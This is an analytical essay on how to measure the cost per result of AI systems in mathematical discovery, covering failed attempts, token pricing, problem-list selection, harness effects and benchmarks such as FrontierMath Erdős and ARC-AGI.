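Reasoning models complicate the trade-off because reinforcement learning also changes how well they use test-time compute. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord separated the two effects on the hardest questions of a mathematics benchmark. At a fixed length of reasoning, reinforcement learning added 6 percentage points. It also taught the model to use reasoning 30 times as long well. This added another 28 points but made each use cost 30 times as much.

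*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) concludes that reinforcement learning scales poorly. It bases this on a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On a competition exam, 100 times more test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

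Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the 10,000 figure. OpenAI's chart has only a few points and no numbers on its compute axis, and better training algorithms can change the slope. Epoch AI also notes that more reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that were previously impossible with any amount of test-time compute. An exchange rate has no meaning for such tasks, because p was effectively zero before the extra training.

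Both accounts make it harder to credit progress to search or general reasoning alone. Training enables a model to work productively for longer, and the user then has to pay for the longer work.

### Growth in spending and growth in ability

Either kind of growth can raise the number of discoveries, but spending has a limit. In *OEIS Open*, each tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures settled by about ten percentage points. If that trend continued, going from 30% to 60% would take a thousand times the spending, or about $50,000 per conjecture. Scaling up the Navier–Stokes effort a thousandfold would mean running 10 million agents for 88 hours, at a list price of about $6.5 billion.

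In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord warns that charts can hide how quickly compute use grows. With compute on a logarithmic axis, steady progress looks like a straight line even though each step takes several times more compute than the last. OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on visual puzzles where o1 had scored at most 32%, but its most expensive version used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest o1 version. That o3 version cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. Ord would be more impressed by a curve that rises more steeply or levels off at a higher score than by one that merely shifts towards lower cost.

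In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord found that on software tasks, too, agents completed longer tasks as they used more compute, but only up to a point. Human costs rose in step with the length of the task. At the longest tasks it could manage, OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 for each hour of human work it replaced, against about $120 an hour for a software engineer. Some of the prices were estimates, and the models are from 2025. Ord reads this as evidence that part of the trend towards longer tasks comes from unsustainable growth in spending.

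Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a longer task should cost more, just as it does for a person. On this view, a gain comes from extra spending only if the AI's cost rises relative to what a human would charge, so a model that does ten times as much work for ten times the money has become more capable.

Falling prices also loosen the limit. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability drops 5 to 10 times a year. To score about 27% on its FrontierMath benchmark, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. At the estimated rate, a task that takes a thousand times an ordinary budget today would be affordable on an ordinary one in three to four years. Epoch AI cautions that the trend may slow and that benchmarks may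 overstate the ability of small, cheap models.

A forecast based on rising budgets therefore depends on how long they can keep rising. A laboratory that started at $50 per problem and multiplied its spending by ten each year would reach $50 million per problem after six years. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord predicts an appreciable slowdown from 2027 for this reason.

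## What cost per result measures

Whether budgets can keep growing depends partly on what a discovery costs, but the published costs are hard to compare. OpenAI's ten August results cost about $200 each in tokens, while its executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof at millions of dollars. The gap comes partly from the difficulty of the problems and partly from what each figure includes.

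Suppose a system makes one attempt at every problem on a list and solves k of them. Its successful attempts cost S dollars in total, and its failed attempts cost F dollars. People then quote one of two averages:

cost per success = S / k

all-in cost per result = (S + F) / k.

The cost per success is lower, often much lower, because it leaves out the failures. It would be the right price for someone who knew beforehand which problems the system could solve, but on a discovery task nobody knows that. Someone who has already spent money and is wondering whether to spend more needs another figure:

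marginal cost per further result = extra spending / extra problems solved.

If every failed attempt runs up to a spending cap of B dollars, and the system solves a share s of the problems, then

all-in cost per result = cost per success + B · (1 − s) / s.

If a system solves a fraction s of the problems, it has (1 − s)/s failures per success. This ratio is 1 for a system that solves half the problems and about 32 for one that solves 3%.

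### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős so that outsiders could work out all of these figures. Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked 68 that looked especially difficult and interesting from the 652 still open in August 2026. He included only problems whose solutions a person could expect to publish in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or a disproof that Lean accepted.

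A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. In problem 126, Erdős conjectured that if you add any n whole numbers in pairs, the number of different primes dividing the sums grows faster than log n. Astra proved this for $247. It also disproved the conjecture in problem 74, for $218. That problem concerns infinite networks in which, after deleting a few links from any finite piece, you can colour its points with two colours so that linked points differ. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however few deletions each piece required. Astra showed that three colours are enough for the whole network if the pieces require few enough deletions.

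The cost per success was about $230. The 66 failures cost $300 each, or $19,800 in all, which brings the total to about $20,300. Including the failures, each result cost about $10,000, more than 40 times the cost per success.

GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved nothing, so their cost per result is undefined. Running each one cost about $20,400. A buyer who tried all five models, not knowing which to choose, would have paid about $51,000 for each of Astra's two solutions.

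Two successes are also too few to estimate the cost per result precisely. If the 68 problems were a random sample of similar problems, a standard 95% interval for Astra's success rate would run from about 0.4% to 10%. The all-in cost per result could then be from about $3,000 to about $80,000.

Adamczewski and Bloom then ran Astra on the same problems many more times, with larger budgets and varying setups. These runs solved three more problems.

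| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The same model's most expensive success on problem 74 cost almost six times as much as its cheapest, so a cost based on one successful attempt depends partly on luck.

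The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, or about 2% of overall spending, which was more than $220,000 according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Counting all spending, each of the five solved problems cost about $44,000. Spending roughly $200,000 beyond the original run led to three more solved problems, at a marginal cost of about $67,000 each.

Most of the extra money went on problems that Astra never solved. It made 172 attempts at 56 of them, between two and five on each, and all failed. It solved problems 74 and 126 on all ten tries. The unsolved problems are why repeated attempts yield so few new results, and they explain how the price per result could more than quadruple while the model stayed the same.

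The five solutions are still notable. Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The task is to find a set of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, with the largest number, N, as small as possible. The powers of 2 work, with N = 2ⁿ⁻¹, and the best earlier construction got N down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that N could not go below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but Astra showed that it can go below any such fraction.

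Others were also working on the list, and Epoch AI reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August. The newer solutions can't be added to the price series because OpenAI hasn't published what it spent on each problem.

### From $10 to $127

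Counting failed attempts also changes the cost per result on easier problems. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, at an average of $10 per success and with a cap of $50 per attempt. If all 345 failures ran to the cap, they cost $17,250. Adding $1,470 for the successes and dividing by 147 gives about $127 per success. This is an upper limit for that run, because an attempt could also end at the 72-hour time limit before reaching the cap.

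Counting failures can reverse a ranking. *OEIS Open* gives GPT-5.5 an average cost of $6 per success, which is lower than that of Opus. But GPT-5.5 settled only 26% of the conjectures, against 30% for Opus, so on the same assumption of $50 per failure its all-in cost per success was higher, at about $148. AlphaProof Nexus had about the same cost per success as Opus but settled only 9%. If it had also spent $50 on each failure, its all-in cost would have been about $520, four times that of Opus.

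For the marginal cost we need a cost–success curve, which plots the share of a fixed set of problems solved against the budget per problem. On these conjectures, each tenfold increase in spending added about ten percentage points. Near a cap of B dollars, one more dollar per problem therefore raises the share solved by

0.10 / (B · ln 10),

where ln 10 is about 2.30. Only problems that are still unsolved use the extra dollar, and they make up a share 1 − s of the list. Dividing the extra spending by the extra results gives

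marginal cost per further result = (1 − s) · B · ln 10 / 0.10.

With s = 30% and B = $50, this comes to about $800. Raising the cap from $50 to $51 costs about $345 across the unsolved conjectures on the list and yields less than half a solution.

The table applies the same curve to three caps. The last row goes past the $200 at which the measurements end.

| Cap per conjecture | Share solved | Cost per success | All-in cost per result | Marginal cost per further result |
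|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 20% | $1 | $21 | $90 |
| $50 | 30% | $7 | $124 | $800 |
| $500 | 40% | $54 | $800 | $6,900 |

A straight line is only a rough fit. At the $50 cap it gives a cost per success of $7, but the actual average was $10. The slope is also approximate, and a slope of eight points per tenfold increase instead of ten would raise the $800 to about $1,000. The formula also requires that an attempt can resume where it stopped. Someone who has to restart failed attempts from the beginning pays for the first $50 twice.

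A laboratory can therefore honestly quote $1, $21 or $90 for the same model on the same conjectures at the same $5 cap. Lowering the cap also makes every figure in the table look better while the system solves fewer problems, so a cost per result means little without the share of problems solved.

### What a dollar of tokens buys

OpenAI had not yet published prices for Astra, so Adamczewski and Bloom's software priced Astra's tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that stopped at a recorded $300 had actually cost $545 to $572.

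They corrected for this afterwards by recalculating every cost at the real prices and counting only solutions that cost at most $300. That ruled out the disproof of problem 1, which Astra had found in the same run for $405. With the original price list, the same model, tokens and proofs would have scored three out of 68.

The correction also leaves out some spending. If the 65 attempts that ran out of budget used about $560 each, the run cost about $37,000 for three solutions, or roughly $12,400 each. On that count, the later attempts added only two problems, at a marginal cost of more than $90,000 each instead of $67,000. The budget tool also understated spending, showing about $160 when the agent had spent $300. The agent might have worked differently if the tool had shown how little was left.

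List prices change for reasons unrelated to mathematics. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and its successor, Fable 5.2, at $8 and $40. An attempt with the same token counts was therefore 20% cheaper on Fable 5.2. Google sold Gemini 4 Carbon at half price until 30 November, so a discovery that cost $100 in tokens that day would have cost $200 the next day for the same computation.

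Cost per result also depends on how the customer buys the tokens, so two methods that use the same number of tokens can cost different amounts. Anthropic charges half the standard price for batches, in which a customer submits many requests together and waits for the answers, and double for a faster mode. An attempt that costs $300 at the standard price could cost $150 in a batch or $600 in the faster mode. Plain sampling can send all its requests at once, so it suits batches much better than an agent that has to read each reply from Lean before it continues.

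A price is useful for working out what it would cost a customer to repeat the work. It is a poorer measure of how much computation was used, because it also has to cover the seller's profit and the cost of developing the model, and because competition can push it down.

### Which problems are on the list

By January 2026, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven were tracking AI attempts at Erdős problems in a database. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) reports that one to two per cent of the attempts succeeded, mostly on the easier problems. Terence Tao estimated the same range for the share of open Erdős problems that AI could solve with minimal human help.

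Astra's 3% in September is a much bigger achievement than 2% of all the problems on Bloom's website, because Astra's list was a selection of 68 that Bloom had made. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarises Tao's caveats, including that Erdős's problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude". Many of the easier ones have stayed open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried them. Bloom had criticised the use of his whole website as a benchmark for this reason, and he selected the 68 to try to fix the problem.

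The cost per result depends on which problems are on the list. With a $300 cap per problem, a system that solves 1.5% of its problems costs about $20,000 in failed attempts for each success, and one that solves 30% costs $700. Moving to an easier list can cut the cost per result almost thirtyfold without any change to the system. The list of integer-sequence conjectures was easier by design. Google DeepMind's team started with 2,649 conjectures and asked Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proof. That selection accounts for part of the difference between $127 and $10,000.

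Even the number of results depends on how questions are divided into entries. Three of the 68 entries concern the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly 1 apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each candidate has its own entry. A proof that the answer is 6 would disprove the other two, so one idea could count as three results. Seven more entries concern Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members are different. Adamczewski and Bloom say that a single insight could in principle settle all seven, though they would be surprised if it did.

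The choice of proof checker can also change the count. When Adamczewski ran the 147 proofs by Claude Opus 4.8 through a second checker, the total fell to 144, mainly because the Lean versions of five conjectures had defects.

### Tao's four criticisms

In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao argued that the evidence for AI's ability in research mathematics had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom set out four shortcomings that he identified:

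- Companies announce successes and not failures, so outsiders see a numerator without a denominator.
- They often leave out the number of attempts and the compute.
- Nobody outside knows how much the mathematicians involved steered the work, because the prompts and conversations stay private.
- It is often unclear how much of a solution already existed in the literature, and so in the model's training data.

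Each of these omissions makes a published price too low or impossible to interpret. F in the formula is unknown if the failures aren't reported, and S is unknown if the attempts and compute aren't. The price is too low if it leaves out the cost of expert steering. It can also be low because the model had already read most of the proof. Earlier in the year, Tao's notes on the Erdős problems listed several cases in which an AI had "solved" a problem whose solution was already published.

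Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth complaint, that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems. Their benchmark addresses most of the five by fixing the problem list, budget and harness in advance, keeping people out of the attempts and reporting every outcome. It uses only open questions, so there is no finished proof in the literature to copy. A solution may still only rearrange known techniques, and experts can take a long time to decide whether it does.

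That protection also weakens over time. Once someone publishes a proof, later models may learn it in training, which would lower their cost per result even if they were no better at finding proofs. Epoch AI plans to drop the problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This was not yet necessary at the end of October, because no model it had tested had training data from after June.

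OpenAI's October release shows how much leaving out failures can change the compute reported per result. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If the model spent as long on each failure, the figure including failures would be 4,000 × 3 / 372, or about 32 hours for each family of results. The true figure could be higher or lower, because OpenAI has not said how long the failures ran. Engadget reports that an advisory group OpenAI consulted had recommended publishing compute costs, but the company gave only the average.

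Some failures go unpublished for reasons other than publicity. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which some agents write proofs in ordinary prose and others check them. They tried it on 18 unsolved research questions, and it solved five. They withheld the full details of the unsuccessful cases, partly because mathematicians were still working on some of the questions. But they reported the total number attempted, which gives a success rate of 28%.

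### Work that nobody bills for

The experts in that study also did a good deal of unpaid work. Seven of them proposed the questions, and they checked the resulting proofs. In one configuration the system wrote 214 candidate proofs, and its own checking agents accepted 17. The experts read those 17 and agreed with all of them, so the agents had saved them from reading nearly 200 bad proofs.

Other projects need far more reading. In the second round of First Proof, a test built from mathematicians' own research problems, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three referees per submission. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing grade. As an illustration, if each review took a day and a referee's day were worth $800, the reviews would have cost about $62,000 to $94,000, or $9,000 to $13,000 per solved problem. That is as much as Astra's all-in token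 cost on the Erdős problems, and the organisers have to repeat the reviews for every new system.

Lean removes most of this checking, but the model has to do the extra work of writing the proof in a form Lean accepts. OpenAI's proof about unit distances is 18 pages in ordinary prose. The Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relies on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. An attempt with a $300 budget may find the right argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean. The $10,000 figure therefore includes the cost of writing the proof in Lean, which OpenAI left out of its August price, so part of the difference between the two figures doesn't come from finding proofs.

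Neither figure covers the preparation, which for the Erdős list included choosing the problems and getting their statements into Lean. Both also leave out the work of understanding the results. Bloom rewrote the disproof of problem 1 in terms of lattices, which he found more natural, and posted sketches of all five solutions as placeholders until experts prepare proper papers.

### Tokens, chip-hours, energy and experts' time

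Some researchers prefer to count tokens because dollar cost combines so many factors. Token counts are unaffected by discounts and price cuts, so they work well for comparing two methods that use the same model. They are misleading across models, because a large model does much more computation per token than a small one. They also count newly written text the same as text the model rereads, although rereading takes far less computation.

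Chip-hours, the number of processors multiplied by the hours they run, measure computation more directly than cost does. They still depend on the type of chip and how much of its capacity the operator uses, and companies seldom publish them. One exception is the figure for AlphaProof's unsuccessful run on the Erdős problems, about 64 chip-hours per problem.

Energy use is easy to estimate from chip-hours, but the estimate is hard to verify. If each chip draws one kilowatt, including cooling, those 64 chip-hours use 64 kilowatt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $6, compared with roughly $140 to rent the chips. Energy use matters for questions about power grids or emissions, but electricity is a small part of the cost of a discovery.

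Many readers want to use a price to compare a system with a human expert. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that $10,000 may be modest for an important open problem. At $120 an hour, the rate Toby Ord used for a software engineer, $10,000 would pay for about 83 hours, or two weeks of work. Few mathematicians could expect to solve such a problem in that time.

But the comparison should count failed human attempts too. People worked on problem 1 on and off for 95 years, and nobody has added up their hours. Including those hours would make human solutions look very expensive, though the same years also produced partial results, techniques and trained mathematicians, and Astra could use the published part of that work for free.

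Mathematicians also spend much of their time deciding what to prove, which none of these benchmarks require. Daniel Litt, a mathematician whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, finds that in his own research "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them".

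## How to tell a more general method from a bigger budget

A system's cost per result can fall because its method copes better with new problems. It can also fall because somebody spent more beforehand, on training data or on preparing the problems. François Chollet, an AI researcher, faced a similar difficulty when he asked what intelligence tests for machines should measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks, his formula comes to roughly

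intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)].

Priors are the information a system has before it starts a task, and experience is the data and practice it gets on that task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test differs from that data and practice. Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of the shortest computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for computing scores.

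Suppose two programs each solve 80% of a new kind of puzzle, one after studying 100,000 examples and the other after three. They would get the same score on a test of skill, but Chollet's formula would rate the second much higher. ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded to run contests on his test, warns that developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill this way.

Chollet's formula leaves out compute, the resource that large-scale search uses most. He suggested it only as a possible addition. Under the formula as written, a system that sees three examples and then tries a million answers does as well as one that sees three examples and finds the rule immediately.

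### A price beside every score

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows three to five pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two tries and must get every cell right. The puzzle makers know the answers, so these aren't discovery tasks, but ARC Prize has published costs alongside the scores for two years.

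After testing a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, ARC Prize announced that anyone reporting a score would also have to report efficiency. Its report, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), says o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took 57 million tokens per puzzle. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

A year later, ARC Prize verified GPT-5.2 Pro at a higher score and a far lower cost. In a post that Willison quotes, it called this an efficiency improvement of about 390 times. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) surveys 82 approaches, with results up to February 2026, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* gives later results. All scores below are on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the test.

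| When | System | Score | Cost per puzzle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 | ARC Prize |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | Willison |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | $7.17 | Vahdati and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 | Vahdati and colleagues |
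| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 | ARC Prize |

Vahdati and colleagues say the 390-fold fall in cost "largely reflects reduced test-time parallelism", meaning fewer samples per puzzle. The figures for o3 support this, since going from 1,024 samples to 6 cuts its cost by a factor of 170. The cheaper o3 setting costs about 2.3 times as much as GPT-5.2 Pro.

o3 scored 12 points lower when it ran with fewer samples, and GPT-5.2 Pro beat that lower score by 15 points for less than half the money. The figure of 390 looks so large because it is measured from o3's high-sample setting, where OpenAI paid 170 times as much to gain the last 12 points.

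The cost estimates also depend on the price assumed for o3, because OpenAI had not yet set one. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gave a cost of $6,677 for a run of 111 million tokens on 400 public puzzles, or $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize now lists the same run at $66,772, or $600 per million. It repriced o3 twice, settling on $80 per million, but apparently did not update the figure for this run the second time. At $80, the run cost about $8,900. The 390-fold fall in cost is based on the $80 price, and would have been about 290-fold at $60 and 2,900-fold at $600.

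Some of the improvement may also come from practice. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. Vahdati and colleagues say they can't determine whether larger models score higher because they reason better or because developers have optimised for the test.

By November 2026, the price index AnotherWrapper (2026) listed eight models at 97.5% or above on ARC-AGI-1, so its scores no longer separate strong models. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 98.5%, though Flash's tokens cost one-thirteenth as much.

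### Change one thing at a time

The most direct test of a model is to keep the problems, harness and budget fixed and change only the model. FrontierMath Erdős tested five models this way. Moalla and colleagues compared models in their Lean harness, h1, on 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 66 of them with a cap of $25 per problem, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol proved as many with a cap of less than $9. Since h1 was the same in both runs, the saving came from the model or its token price.

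The result of this test can depend on the harness. In AxProverBase, a minimal agent that rewrites its whole proof after each error, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5. In h1, Gemini did better than Opus at the same budget because it made better use of the tools and the discount on rereading text. A problem list can also be too hard to rank the models. Four of the five models scored zero on the Erdős problems, so those results can't show which of the four is strongest.

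The reverse test keeps the model fixed and changes the harness. ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest test, places an agent in small games without telling it the rules or the goal. EconoTimes (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness but 99.9% through an adapter. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. According to R&D World, the standard run cost $26,098 and the adapter run $18,817.

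Astra gained 37 points for less money. The two runs may have used different effort settings, so the harness may not explain the whole gap. An adapter that only improves memory would also help on other tasks, unlike a harness full of hints about the games.

Budgets are hard to match because an attempt or a proposal can use different amounts of computation in different systems. Moalla and colleagues point out that one attempt by Goedel-Architect allows up to 16 revisions of its proof plan, while one by AxProverBase allows 50 rounds of work, and both teams report results for a single attempt. Oved and colleagues found that two evolutionary systems given the same number of proposals on the same task could differ 1.9-fold in the number of tokens they used.

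A harness can also look better by luck when researchers run each system only a few times. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* accounts for this by running its greedy baseline 100 times per problem with small models and 30 times with larger ones. It then draws five of those runs at random, records the best score, and repeats the draw 100,000 times. A new harness also gets five runs, and it counts as better on a problem only if its best score beats the best score in more than 95% of the draws.

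### Compare whole curves

A single score at a single price can't show whether a method improved or its users spent more. A cost–success curve can. On the integer-sequence conjectures, the share solved followed roughly

s(B) = a + b · log₁₀ B,

where B is the budget per problem and b is about ten percentage points. If a new method does the work of g times as much money, its curve is

s(B) = a + b · log₁₀ B + b · log₁₀ g.

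On a plot of the share of conjectures settled against budget, spending more moves a system along its curve, while a better method raises the curve by the same amount at every budget. A method ten times as efficient would settle ten percentage points more of these conjectures at $5, $50 and $500.

Between the two o3 results, the score rises about 5.3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in cost. Extending that line down to $11.64 per puzzle gives a score of about 74%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at that price, about 17 points higher, so extra spending per puzzle can't explain the difference. But a line drawn through two results is rough, and the newer model's training may have included more puzzles of this kind.

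ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects each model's results at different levels of effort, and notes that the lines usually flatten as the model thinks for longer. Claude Opus 4.8's score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 88.0% to 92.5% as its cost per puzzle rose from $0.67 to $2.33.

If the seller halves its token price, the whole curve also moves left on a chart in dollars, even if the method hasn't changed. When both runs use the same model, it helps to draw a second chart in tokens.

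The gap between two curves can also change with the budget, as it did when Oved and colleagues compared evolutionary search with plain sampling.

### Take a frozen system somewhere new

A general method should keep working in new fields with little preparation, but hardly anyone tests this. In such a test, the developer would freeze the model, the prompts and the harness. Someone else would then pick problems from fields the developer did not prepare for and record how many hours people spend on each problem before the system can start.

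ARC Prize has done something close to the first half of this by replacing its test. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grid format but combines several rules in one puzzle and is designed to resist brute-force search. ARC Prize's *analyzing o3 with arc agi* reports that the released version of o3, which differs from the preview, scored below 3% on it. Vahdati and colleagues found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for every type of method they surveyed.

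That fall is partly because ARC-AGI-2 is harder. The average person solved 77% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in one study and 60% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in another. People's scores fell by only about a fifth, so most of the systems' fall probably reflects how closely they had fitted the older puzzles.

Practice can then close the gap. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per puzzle, and Vahdati and colleagues note that the winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to do so. In results released on 4 December 2026, four teams scored above 85%, and the best scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The winning programs are open source, so someone could run them unchanged on a new type of puzzle to measure how much of the gain carries over.

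ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Chollet's formula because it counts the actions a system takes in a game, which are a kind of experience, and compares them with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that brute-force approaches need far more actions than people, while leading models tend to play within the human range once they understand a game. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. Models from early 2026 had all scored below 1% on the same test, so the improvement came from something other than more tries.

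Companies don't publish their training data, so it is hard to be sure that a field is unfamiliar to a model. A low score may also be due to the harness, as Astra's 62.7% partly was. And developers can build knowledge of a field into the prompt or the training before the count begins.

### Cheap baselines and unsolved problems

ARC also shows why a comparison needs a baseline that involves no reasoning. ARC Prize says that simple programs that enumerate possible rules had reached up to 50% on ARC-AGI-1 years before GPT-4o scored 5%. A language model that scored 40% would have been a big improvement on GPT-4o but still worse than enumeration. Without the enumeration result, readers would have taken the 40% as a sign of reasoning.

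On discovery tasks, plain sampling and non-AI programs can serve as baselines. For example, off-the-shelf optimisers beat AlphaEvolve at packing 32 circles. Baselines are misleading when little effort has gone into them, as with the weak one used for Goedel-Architect. A fair comparison gives the baseline as many tokens and as much tuning as the new method.

The model may also have already read the answer. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this by using only open problems, though Adamczewski and Bloom note that a small tweak that people had missed may solve even a famous one. First Proof uses research problems whose authors have solved them but never posted the proofs, so every problem is known to be solvable. By contrast, if a model fails on an open problem, that may only mean that nobody can solve it.

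### Which studies pass

| Study | Swaps models at equal budget | Swaps harnesses at equal budget | Whole curves | Frozen system in new fields, preparation counted | Plain sampling or non-AI baseline | Unsolved at training cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gideoni and colleagues, $20 comparison | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Oved and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
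| *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| *OEIS Open* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mostly |
| Moalla and colleagues, h1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, FrontierMath Erdős | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | No | No | No | Partly | No | Unclear |

The harness study looks worse here than it is, since it has the best statistics of the seven. It matched the number of model replies instead of tokens, with 1,600 replies per run for its smallest models and 160 for its largest. *OEIS Open* is rated "mostly" because AlphaProof Nexus had already settled 44 of its conjectures.

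No study shows that its method works in new fields without being adapted. Gideoni and colleagues covered mathematical bounds, programming contests and machine-learning competitions, but they adapted their baselines as they went. OpenAI used largely one procedure on about 4,000 problems, but it did not publish the list of problems or the hours its staff spent on the work.

### One tenfold fall, two explanations

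The following example is invented. Company A and company B each announce that their cost per result has fallen from $10,000 to $1,000 in a year, failures and human preparation included. For either company,

cost per result = (T · p + H) / s,

where T is the number of tokens per attempt, p is the price per token, H is the cost of preparing one problem, and s is the share of problems solved. Both began with 20 million tokens per attempt at $20 per million, $100 of preparation and a 5% success rate, which gives ($400 + $100) / 0.05 = $10,000.

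| Change, in order | Company A | Cost after | Company B | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token price, per million | $20 to $10 | $6,000 | $20 to $15 | $8,000 |
| Easier problems | success 5% to 20% | $1,500 | same list | $8,000 |
| Human preparation, per problem | $100 to $50 | $1,250 | $100 to $20 | $6,400 |
| Better method | 20 to 15 million tokens | $1,000 | success 5% to 32% | $1,000 |

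At company A, most of the drop in cost came from cheaper tokens and an easier list of problems. Its better method cut the cost by a fifth. At company B, the method cut the cost more than sixfold on the company's original problems.

Suppose that next year token prices stop falling and the easy problems run out, so both companies go back to the original list. Company A's success rate returns to 5% and its cost per result rises to $4,000, or $3,250 if it cuts its tokens by another quarter. Company B's cost stays at $1,000 without further progress, and could fall as low as $320 if it learned to solve every problem. Extending both companies' tenfold falls in cost by another year would have given a forecast of $100 for each.

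An outsider could tell the companies apart by asking each to run last year's system on this year's list. At last year's prices, company A's old system would produce results for $2,500 because its new problems are easier, while company B's would still cost $10,000.

The exact split depends on the order of the steps. Halving the preparation cost saved company A 17% in the table, but it would have saved 10% if it had come first, when tokens were a larger part of the bill. Averaging over all the orders removes this dependence. The main conclusion is the same in any order.

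### How to game a target

If a government or an investor sets a target of $1,000 per result, the easiest way to reach it is to change the list, as Company A shows. A company could also drop problems after failing on them, or split one theorem into three results. It sets its own token price, so it can halve most of the bill by announcing a discount.

A subtler way is to move spending to work the target doesn't count. A company could generate thousands of practice problems like the ones on the list and train on them, as the ARC contestants did with synthetic puzzles. Test-time cost would fall, and the cost per result would leave out the training bill. In Chollet's terms the system would have gained experience, so it might be no more general than before. Staff could also spend months writing checkers and hints before the official run begins.

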